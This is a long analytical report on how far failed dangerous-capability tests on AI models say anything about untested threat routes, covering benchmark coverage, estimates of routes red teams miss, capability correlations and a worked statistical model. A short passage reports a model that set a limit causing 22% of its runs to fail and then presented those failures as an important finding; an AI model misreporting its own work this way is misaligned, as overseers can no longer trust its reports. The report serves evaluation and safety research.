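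| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

The 88% for manipulation is misleading because it comes mostly from questions about hallucination and bias. Ordinary exam questions were counted as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement. A model could get thousands of these questions wrong and still be good at persuading people.

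The study's zeros reflect only the tests it included. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, which they judged to have little direct relevance to safety. They also left out SecureBio, a biological test that appears in their own table of what OpenAI and Anthropic use. The study did not cover the developers' internal tests of cyber operations and automated AI research either. It therefore shows that weak results on popular general benchmarks are almost no evidence about loss of control, but not that nobody tests for it.

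A year later, a project that builds on this work had tests under all four headings. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and ran them on 18 models. They still describe the coverage as uneven, with some harms possibly weakly represented or absent. Their main scores also measure how safely a model behaves, so a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it can still get a reassuring score. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 reported understanding what the score represented, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent.

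Estimates of coverage depend on which benchmarks researchers include. Prandi and colleagues found no questions about AI systems colluding or conflicting with one another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which looks only at tests for AI agents, rates coverage as high for multi-agent risks and low for risks from the surrounding environment and ecosystem.

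The widest of these reviews sorts tests by how much people already knew about the danger. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, classified 210 safety benchmarks:

- 170 test for risks that researchers have already verified, such as biased answers or known ways to get round a model's refusals.
- 33 look for new forms of a risk that researchers expect but do not fully understand.
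- Five deal with problems that other researchers have documented but that rarely enter safety testing, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.
- Two can reveal dangers that nobody had predicted.

Only 72 of the benchmarks, or 34%, document their blind spots, and four-fifths check for something people had already found. This is strong evidence against treating the existing tests as a random sample of hazards. It doesn't show how many other dangers exist, because researchers can measure coverage only against hazards that someone has already listed.

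### How the answer depends on counting

The sampling calculation also needs a number of routes, and a hazard space doesn't come divided into units. Suppose that a developer recognises ten domains and has tested three, all with reassuring results. With a uniform prior, the chance that every untested item is harmless is the number tested plus one, divided by the total number plus one. That gives 4/11, or 36%. The developer could also split some or all of the domains into ten routes each:

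| What the developer counts | Tested | Untested | Chance that the next is dangerous | Chance that all the untested are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains | 3 | 7 | 20% | 36% |
| Every domain split into ten routes | 30 | 70 | 3% | 31% |
| Only the tested domains split | 30 | 7 | 3% | 82% |
| Only the untested domains split | 3 | 70 | 20% | 5% |

The model and the hazards are the same in every row, yet the chance that all the untested items are harmless ranges from 5% to 82%. The count that gives 82% is the one developers are most likely to make by accident, because they know the tested domains well enough to list dozens of routes there but may have only a heading for an untested one.

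Thirty failures in three domains are weaker evidence about untested routes than thirty failures spread across thirty domains. Two biological routes probably require much the same knowledge, so failure on one makes failure on the other less surprising and therefore less informative. The calculation does not account for this, because it treats every pair of routes as equally similar. Researchers would have to measure how similar abilities are across domains, since counting failures cannot establish it.

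The number of dangerous routes also does not measure the amount of risk. Car engineers have to make this distinction under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions fall short even though nothing has broken. The standard separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the number of scenarios in each group does not represent their risk. A scenario may matter little because drivers seldom meet it.

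Human attackers make the problem harder because they can search for a route that works, rather than coming across it by chance, and then use it repeatedly. Even if only 1% of routes are dangerous, more than 1% of attacks could succeed.

### Estimating the routes that nobody has found

Ecologists have long had to estimate how many species they have missed. One of their methods, *Good–Turing estimation*, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a species not seen before. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised the method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953.

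A hypothetical red team makes 200 attempts to misuse a model, using 40 different strategies, 12 of which appear only once. Only those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199 attempts. The chance that the next attempt uses a new strategy is therefore about 12/200, or 6%.

The same formula gives 3/3, or 100%, for three hazard domains that were each chosen once. This isn't a serious forecast, because the method uses how often seen species recur to make estimates about unseen ones, and a list of chosen categories contains no recurrences.

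*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing, treating each path through the software as a species. In its main example, a program called a *fuzzer* fed random variations of image files to image-reading software, looking for crashes. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. No input had caused a crash, and a crash would count as a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause one was at most about 7 in a million.

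Böhme estimated the total number of species by squaring the number seen exactly once, dividing by double the number seen exactly twice, and adding the result to the number already found. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had seen 447 paths once and 70 twice, which implied about 1,430 missing paths and suggested that it had found 78% of the total. After a week, it had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths. By that later estimate, it had already found about 91% at 12 hours, so the early estimate was too pessimistic.

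As Böhme points out, these figures apply only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate. A red team's estimate is limited in the same way. The 6% would apply to the next attempt by that team, with its own habits and knowledge, but not to an attempt by a state laboratory or a strategy that a model devises for itself.

Something similar may be possible for the errors of language models. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one area of use, the number of recurring failure types grows only logarithmically with the number of failures observed, so each doubling of the failures would add about the same number of new types. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this by counting the types in samples of increasing size. Even if the pattern were confirmed, it would describe errors in everyday use, which may be a poor guide to strategies for causing severe harm.

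Carmakers can at least sample real-world hazards by driving, but they too may not find enough of them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if much of the danger comes from a very long list of rare events, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost too much.

### Two red teams and the routes both of them miss

*Capture-recapture* can estimate a total from only two lists. A column from USENIX (2015), an association for computing professionals, explains the method with frogs in a pond. You catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. Red teams can do the same with threat routes. Suppose one team lists 30 routes, and a second team, working independently, lists 24, of which 18 are also on the first list. The second team has found 60% of the first team's routes. If it has also found 60% of all routes, there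 are 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36 different routes, so about four are on neither list.

This estimate assumes that every route is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 20 obvious routes and 70 obscure ones. The first team finds all the obvious routes and 10 obscure ones. The second finds 17 obvious and seven obscure ones, and only one obscure route is on both lists. The lists again have 30 and 24 routes, with 18 in common, so the formula again gives 40. But there are 90 routes, and the teams have missed 54 instead of four. The estimate is too low because the lists overlap mostly on routes that were easy to find.

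Statisticians face the same problem when they count people killed by the police. According to HRDAG (2015), a group that applies statistics to human rights, lists of victims favour those who were well known or who died in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses. Other deaths are more likely to be missing from every list. In AI, the routes described in published threat models are like the well-known victims, because any two red teams will probably have read about them.

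Hospitals have tried this method on hazards. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues asked two groups of five staff to list what could go wrong in a London service for patients on a blood-thinning drug, with each group using a different structured procedure. One group listed 61 risks and the other 72, and each missed more than half of the risks the other found. Potts and colleagues estimated that there were 190 risks in all, of which the two groups together had found only about 110.

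Even this estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. For example, one group listed a failure to notice a patient's special requirements, while the other listed only transport needs. Potts and colleagues counted such partial matches as half a match. Counting them as full matches would lower the total to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 260. Two red teams would face the same choice if one described a broad attack and the other described a special case of it.

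The estimate of 190 was probably still too low. Both groups worked from the same diagram, which showed only the tasks the service directly controlled. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, but both lists largely omitted those risks. Two red teams that start from a developer's list of tracked categories could likewise agree closely while missing the same hazards outside it.

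People listing hazards can miss common ones because they don't think of them, whereas a fuzzer tends to miss paths that few inputs reach. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two hospital teams' lists of possible failures with 22 real incidents involving two antibiotics. Nine of the incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of these were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure in the hospitals' records.

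More lists help only if they differ enough. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded AI agent sessions while repeatedly interrupting the software that collected two kinds of activity log, then estimated how many actions had gone unrecorded. Because both logs lost records in the same interruptions, the 95% range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs, and the estimates were about 54 actions too low on average. When he added a record of what the agents had left behind at the end, the range contained the true number in 269 runs.

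In simulations, Theodoro also found that a moderate violation of the method's assumptions could make most of the estimates wrong while hardly widening their ranges, so a developer could not have spotted the problem from the numbers alone. The earlier uses he describes include estimating how complete a language-model security audit was and how many errors a set of labels contained. These are close to red teaming, but none of them involves counting threat routes to severe harm.

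A developer who wanted to estimate how many threat routes a red team had missed would do better to compare the team's list with a different kind of source, such as records of real incidents, than to hire a second team with the same training. A high estimate would be a good reason to distrust the list, but a low one would be much weaker evidence that the list is complete, since two teams with the same blind spots would also produce a low estimate.

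## How closely do AI capabilities rise together across domains?

Researchers can estimate how similar two hazard domains are by giving many models the same tests in both and checking whether the models that do well in one also do well in the other. Most of the evidence comes from public *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can run on a model. Results from hazard tests would be more relevant, but few of these tests have published scores for many models.

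### How researchers measure a common ability

Suppose six models take tests of biology, hacking and planning, with these invented scores:

| Model | Released | Biology | Hacking | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 2022 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| C | 2023 | 30 | 33 | 35 |
| D | 2026 | 61 | 80 | 70 |
| E | 2026 | 66 | 72 | 64 |
| F | 2026 | 74 | 65 | 78 |

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from 1 for perfect agreement, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for exact opposites. A *rank correlation* uses only the models' order on each test, which helps when tests use different scales.

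Models A, B, C and E each have the same rank in biology as in hacking. D is third in biology and first in hacking, and F is the reverse, so each moves two places. To get the rank correlation, we square the differences and add them, which gives 8. We then multiply by 6, divide by *n*(*n*² − 1), where *n* is the number of models, and subtract the result from 1. For six models, that is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. Planning has a rank correlation of 0.89 with biology and 0.77 with hacking.

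*Principal component analysis* summarises many scores with a few numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between models. The second captures the most of what remains, and so on. In the example, the first component of the ranks gives the three tests almost equal weights and accounts for 87% of the variation. Researchers call a component a *general factor* when it is this dominant and every test counts positively towards it.

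The size of the general factor follows almost directly from the correlations. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. The average correlation in the example is 0.81, which gives 87% for three tests. With many tests, the share is close to the average correlation.

A general factor of 87% is weaker support for reasoning from one domain to another than it sounds. The three newest models in the example, D, E and F, rank in opposite orders in biology and hacking, so their rank correlation is −1. D is the weakest of the three in biology but the best of all six at hacking. The overall rank correlation of 0.77 comes from the large gap between the 2026 models and the older ones.

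Correlations also don't reflect how hard the tests are. If every hacking score rose by 15 points, the correlations would stay the same, even though more models might then cross a capability threshold.

### Early studies of the general factor

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of this question, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, rather than one general ability, described the scores best and together accounted for 82% of the variation. They were comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is predicting the next word.

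The correlation between reasoning and comprehension was 0.51, but between reasoning and language modelling it was only 0.22, with a 95% range from −0.14 to 0.53, so those two may be unrelated. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which suggests that one change in training can push two abilities in opposite directions. The statistical model fit the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few AI models, but a second method less sensitive to small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way.

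A year later, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reported a much stronger general factor, using 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The second component emphasised maths and coding, and the third mainly programming.

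The two results differ less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues used a method that divides shared variation among several related factors, whereas the first principal component captures as much of that variation as possible. Ruan and colleagues also included models of very different sizes within each family, and a large model usually beats a small one from the same family on everything.

Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to work out how benchmark scores relate to performance on *agent* tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. They then accurately predicted GPT-4's agent performance from its ordinary benchmark scores. This is good evidence that tests of one kind can forecast results of another kind. But they needed the weaker models' scores on the agent tasks to find the relationship, and no such scores exist for a threat route that nobody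 has tested on any model.

### What recent benchmarks show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks in maths, coding, reasoning and a mixed category. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a maths benchmark almost as well as its rank on another maths benchmark does. This is some of the clearest support for the idea that a common cause drives performance across domains.

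Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The medians are more reliable than the correlation for any one pair because they summarise about a hundred pairs, but the same models appear in many pairs, so those correlations aren't independent.

Epoch AI combines benchmarks like these into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of a principal component analysis explained only about half of the variation in the underlying data. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5, lower than the medians from the 15 benchmarks. The true figure may be lower still, because many models lacked scores on some benchmarks and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates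 from similar models, which can make scores look more correlated than they are.

The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at office tasks and operating a computer, but relatively poor at understanding video and very hard maths. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The bottom five were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks this pattern matches what Anthropic was trying to build.

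Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of them. The benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Claude's strength at agent tasks did not make it exceptional at advanced maths.

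In a deep world, a model that fails in biology probably lacks something it would also need for untested threat routes in other domains. In a contingent world, it may have failed because its developer put little work into biology, in which case the failure isn't evidence about areas where the developer did more.

Epoch AI suggests telling the two possibilities apart by testing models on an unusual benchmark that none of them has trained on and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Such a test would closely resemble an untested threat route. But outsiders don't know what the models have seen in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual.

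### Is the general factor getting weaker?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked the general factor over time using scores from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of maths, coding and graduate-level science. The first component, which represents the general factor, accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in human intelligence tests.

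Krakauer then split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science. The last column gives the smallest share that the first component could have had, given only the number of models and tests.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Smallest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 50% |
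| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 25% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 25% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 33% |

In the second period, developers improved their models mostly by making them larger, and scores rose together. In the last period, some developers released models, such as OpenAI's o1, that reason at length before answering. These models did especially well on harder maths, and a second component grew to more than half the size of the first. Krakauer concludes that models are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

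When Krakauer added the models one at a time and kept all the earlier ones, the first component's share never fell below 90%, and it ended at 93%. The full set, which includes the last four models, looks nearly one-dimensional, but those four look much less so when compared only with one another.

Some pairs of benchmarks were almost uncorrelated. The correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, was only 0.04. Krakauer suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent. However, the sample was small, and the early models were never tested on MMLU-Pro, which is newer. If the models tested on both were all fairly good at coding, their HumanEval scores would have varied little, which can hide a real relationship.

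Krakauer also removed the first component and examined the remaining differences. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. The method produces most of this negative correlation, so it is weak evidence that skill in one area comes at the expense of another. After we subtract what five equally weighted tests share, each model's remainders must add up to zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25.

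Competition maths and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school maths and coding (0.53), but school maths and graduate-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80). Two models with the same general score could therefore have quite different strengths. The grouping was only partly stable, since the correlation between competition maths and science almost disappeared among models released from April to September 2024.

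### Do hazard domains follow the same pattern?

The benchmarks discussed so far measure ordinary abilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared general capability with scores on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. They measured the general capability of 26 chat models by taking the first principal component of their scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They also estimated the computing power used to train most of the models.

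| Hazard knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemical | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cyber | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these figures as negative numbers because they score a model as less safe the more hazardous knowledge it has. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing. Hazardous knowledge therefore correlated with general capability about as strongly as scores on the two exams correlate with each other.

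These results let us estimate how closely the hazard domains are correlated. If biological and cyber knowledge had only general capability in common, their correlation would be the product of each one's correlation with general capability, 0.875 × 0.860, or about 0.75. For biological and chemical knowledge, it would be about 0.71. This somewhat supports OpenAI's use of biological tests as the indicator for chemical weapons, at least where the danger comes from what a model knows.

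The support is limited because the models were from 2024 or earlier and ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. WMDP also tests knowledge, while the current biological tests at OpenAI's Critical level require a model to make scientific predictions. A model could know a lot about viruses and still be poor at predicting how a new variant will behave.

In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects, all from MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. The median correlation between pairs of subjects was 0.916. They then estimated a general trait for each model and a separate ability in each subject, and compared the rankings.

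| Subject | Rank correlation with the general trait |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 1.00 |
| Virology | 0.98 |
| Computer security | 0.98 |
| College chemistry | 0.96 |
| High school mathematics | 0.89 |
| Machine learning | 0.85 |
| Global facts | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | 0.44 |

The subjects closest to known hazards follow the general trait almost perfectly, while college mathematics departs from it widely. A developer who knew only a model's results in virology and computer security might conclude that one number describes the model well, and then badly misjudge its mathematical ability. The developer could not have told from the high correlations which subject was the exception.

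The exceptions also affected the overall ranking. When Xie and colleagues forced all 56 subjects to share a single order of models, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places. Many of these models were particularly good at questions that did not fit that order, such as those on moral scenarios, law and elementary mathematics.

The figure of 0.98 is probably too high for the link between virology and the general trait. Xie and colleagues used a method that pulls each subject's estimates towards the general trait. This is a sensible way to reduce error, but it also raises the agreement between the two. The method also gave no weight to 2,589 questions on which better models were no more likely to succeed, and these were unusually common in virology and college chemistry.

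Models answered 17.1% of the discarded questions correctly, compared with 64.5% of the rest. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of the discarded questions may have wrong answer keys or tempting false answers. If others are just very difficult, the general trait poorly predicts performance on the hardest virology questions, which matter most for a dangerous-capability evaluation.

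### A sudden jump in hacking ability

Capabilities can also improve by different amounts in different hazard domains. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen on these ranges.

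Training aimed at hacking could produce a jump like this, and so could general improvements in coding and in carrying out long tasks. Two companies' models jumped in the same season, which fits a shared cause, but both companies could also have decided to train their models on security work. Scores on ordinary software benchmarks might have given some warning of gains that came from coding, but a tester would have needed cyber tests to see gains that came from training on hacking. A failed biology test would not have helped much in either case.

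Epoch AI now tracks cyber ability on a separate index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used that index to compare the best *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download, with the strongest closed models, and found a lag of six to seven months. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months using its own tests. The two estimates agree fairly well, as we would expect within one domain.

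The same measure could help compare domains. If open-weight models were six months behind in both cyber and biology, that would suggest the two abilities advance together. If they were six months behind in cyber but only two months behind in biology, judging them by a cyber test would understate their ability in biology.

### Why these correlations overstate the link

A developer deciding whether to release a model already knows that it is new and how large it is. Failing one test therefore helps predict the result of another only if it adds information beyond the model's age and size. Most published correlations don't show whether it does, because they compare models that differ greatly in age and size.

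As a simplification, suppose each new generation of models improves equally on two tests, and differences between generations account for two-thirds of the variation in scores. Even if the two abilities are unrelated among models of the same generation, the overall correlation will be about 0.67, almost the same as Epoch AI's median of 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the correlation within a generation is 0.3, the overall correlation is 0.77.

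Release date could realistically account for two-thirds of the variation in benchmark scores. Krakauer found that it alone accounted for between 47% and 72% on each of the five benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that release date also affects its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. One of its benchmarks, which measures how long a task models can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so the ranking of those models may vary more from test to test.

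Scores on different benchmarks remain correlated after accounting for improvement over time. Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis on what remained, which is how much better or worse each model scored than usual for its date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. The lowest correlation, between school maths and graduate-level science, was 0.47. This is the best evidence that the general factor reflects more than the passage of time, though it comes from only 19 models and five popular benchmarks.

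Release date does not account for model size, however, because developers often release small and large models together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark data largely reflects the number of parameters. A statistical model that separated size from ability fitted the scores better than the standard factor model and predicted performance on new benchmarks better than the approach of Ruan and colleagues.

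Size is a cause of ability, so removing its effect discards part of what we want to measure when comparing a small model with a large one. This is much less of a concern for a developer comparing two flagship models of similar size, because other differences decide which is stronger.

Large samples can also mislead. About 98% of the models that Xie and colleagues studied were community variants, made by adapting or merging a small number of existing models. Variants tend to inherit the strengths and weaknesses of the original model, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independently trained models would. A wider collection of 591 models described by Krakauer had a general factor of 66%, lower than the 90% from his own 19 models.

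Public benchmarks are also poor substitutes for hazard tests. Developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks that attract attention, so scores may rise together partly because companies work on all of them at once. Developers have no similar commercial reason to improve a model's ability to plan a chemical attack, so that ability could lag behind the general trend, especially if the developer filters hazardous material from the training data. It could also rise unnoticed along with some useful skill that the benchmarks do not measure.

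### Models that tie overall but differ in their strengths

Comparing the best current models avoids most of the problems of age and size. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke the Epoch Capabilities Index down by subject:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra scored two points higher than the other leading model overall and set a record of 170 in maths, but it scored three points lower in software engineering. These differences are small compared with the gap between either model and one from 2023, so they hardly affect a correlation across all models. They are still large enough to change which of the two leads from one domain to another.

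Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, cybersecurity and chip design. It came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. A tester who had tried it only on software engineering would have had little reason to expect it to lead the whole test.

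A high place on the index also does not guarantee success at real work. Epoch AI has been giving models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standards for human employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

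In that round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were close on the index and both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

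Epoch AI later tested six models, including the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index. A model's failure to meet this standard therefore did not show whether it led the index.

The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, and none was a hazard test. But like the more demanding threat routes, they require a model to gather information, use tools and notice when its own work has gone wrong. Anthropic's case that its models fall short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons relies heavily on weaknesses in this kind of judgment.

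## How much risk can remain on untested routes when capabilities are correlated?

After an AI model fails a test, the likelihood that an untested route is dangerous depends on how correlated the capabilities are, how badly the model failed, how hard the untested route is and how many such routes there are. The small statistical model below illustrates how much each of these matters. Its thresholds are invented, so its percentages are not estimates for any real AI system.

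### One test and one untested route

Suppose ability in every domain follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) across AI models. Abilities in any two domains have a correlation of 0.68, Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in different categories. A threat route becomes dangerous when a model's ability in that domain exceeds +2, as it does for about 2.3% of models.

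If a model scores *x* in a tested domain, its ability *y* in an untested one is

*y* = 0.68*x* + *e*,

where *e* is the part of *y* that the score does not predict. The variance of *y* is 1, and 0.68*x* accounts for 0.68², or 0.4624, of it. That leaves 0.5376 for *e*, which therefore has a standard deviation of 0.733. So once we know *x*, the untested ability has a mean of 0.68*x* and a standard deviation of 0.733.

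A model that scores 1.5, a near miss, has an expected ability of 1.02 in the untested domain. The threshold is 0.98 higher, or 1.34 standard deviations, so under a normal distribution the model has about a 9% chance of reaching it. For a model with an average score of 0, the threshold is 2.73 standard deviations away, and the chance is about 0.3%.

The chance was 2.3% before the test, so the near miss raised it about fourfold, even though the model failed. In this example, any score above about 0.8 makes the untested route look more dangerous than it did before the test. If the developer announces the failure but not the score, the chance falls from 2.3% to 1.6%.

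### Twenty untested routes

To work out the risk across several routes, we need to know how their abilities depend on one another. The simplest way to give every pair of domains the same correlation is to assume a single general factor, *g*. Each ability is √0.68 × *g* plus √0.32 × *s*, where *s* is a strength or weakness specific to that domain. *AI Cartography* (2026) similarly models AI benchmarks with one normally distributed general ability and a separate remainder for each test item.

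A test score only narrows the range of likely values for *g*. After a score of 1.5, *g* has a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 0.57. For each possible value of *g*, we can calculate the chance that the model stays below +2 on all 20 routes, each in its own domain, and then average the results. The chance that at least one route is dangerous is about 55% after a near miss and 5% after an average score.

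The 20 routes still share *g* once *x* is known, so if the model is stronger than its score suggested, it is probably stronger on all of them. Calculating the combined risk as 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%, would wrongly treat the routes as independent.

The expected number of dangerous routes is 1.8 in both calculations, but the shared factor concentrates them in fewer models. Models with at least one dangerous route have 3.3 on average, compared with 2.1 if the routes were independent. A developer who assumes independence therefore overestimates the chance that a model has any dangerous routes, but underestimates how many it would have if it did.

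### Why three near misses are worse than one

Suppose the developer tests the model in *n* domains and it scores *x* in each. If the correlation between domains is *r*, the model's ability in an untested domain has an expected value of *nrx*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) and a variance of 1 − *nr*²/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For three tests, the mean is 0.86*x* and the standard deviation is 0.64.

| Domains tested | Near miss: one route | Near miss: at least one of 20 | Average score: one route | Average score: at least one of 20 |
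|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 55% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Three | 14% | 80% | 0.1% | 2% |

A single near miss might come from a particular strength in that domain, so the best guess for another domain is 1.02, well below 1.5. Three near misses are harder to explain that way and suggest that the model is strong in general, so the best guess for a fourth domain rises to 1.30. The extra tests also reduce the uncertainty, which by itself would lower the risk, but the higher expected ability raises it by more. As near misses accumulate, the risk on a single untested route would level off at about 19%.

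Sampling bounds for randomly chosen routes count every failure equally, whatever the score, so three failures are always more reassuring than one. When capabilities are correlated, a model that "failed in all three domains" could have a 0.1% or a 14% chance of being dangerous on the next route, depending on its scores.

### Changing the threshold and the correlation

So far, we have assumed that the untested routes are as hard as the tested one. In the next table, we change only the ability level at which an untested route becomes dangerous, and keep one tested domain and a correlation of 0.68.

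| Threshold of the untested routes | Near miss: one route | Near miss: at least one of 20 | Average score: one route | Average score: at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (easier) | 51% | 98% | 9% | 54% |
| +2 (equally hard) | 9% | 55% | 0.3% | 5% |
| +3 (harder) | 0.3% | 5% | 0.002% | Under 0.1% |

If the untested route requires an ability of only +1, a model that narrowly failed on the tested route has about an even chance of being dangerous on the untested one. An average model facing 20 of these easier routes is about as likely to have a dangerous one as a near-miss model facing 20 routes as hard as the tested one. A wide margin on the tested route therefore gives little protection if the other routes are easier.

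Changing the correlation has a less obvious effect. These figures are for one untested route with a threshold of +2:

| Correlation between domains | After a near miss | After an average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 1% |
| 0.68 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 7% | Under 0.001% |

After a near miss, the risk on an untested route is similar whether the correlation is 0.5 or 0.9. A stronger correlation raises the expected ability in the untested domain but makes a large departure from that expectation less likely, and these effects roughly cancel. After an average score, a stronger correlation makes the untested route look much safer.

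The margin of safety and the relative difficulty of the routes therefore matter at least as much as the correlation. A developer whose model nearly passed would gain little from estimating the correlation more precisely, and more from finding out how hard the untested routes are.

### What the illustration leaves out

Nobody knows the thresholds of untested routes, and they certainly differ. Suppose they vary around +2 with a standard deviation of 1. After an average score, the chance that a given route is dangerous rises from 0.3% to about 5%, and the chance that at least one of 20 is dangerous rises from 5% to about 56%. These chances rise, even though the average difficulty has not changed, because some of the 20 routes are now likely to be much easier than the one the developer tested.

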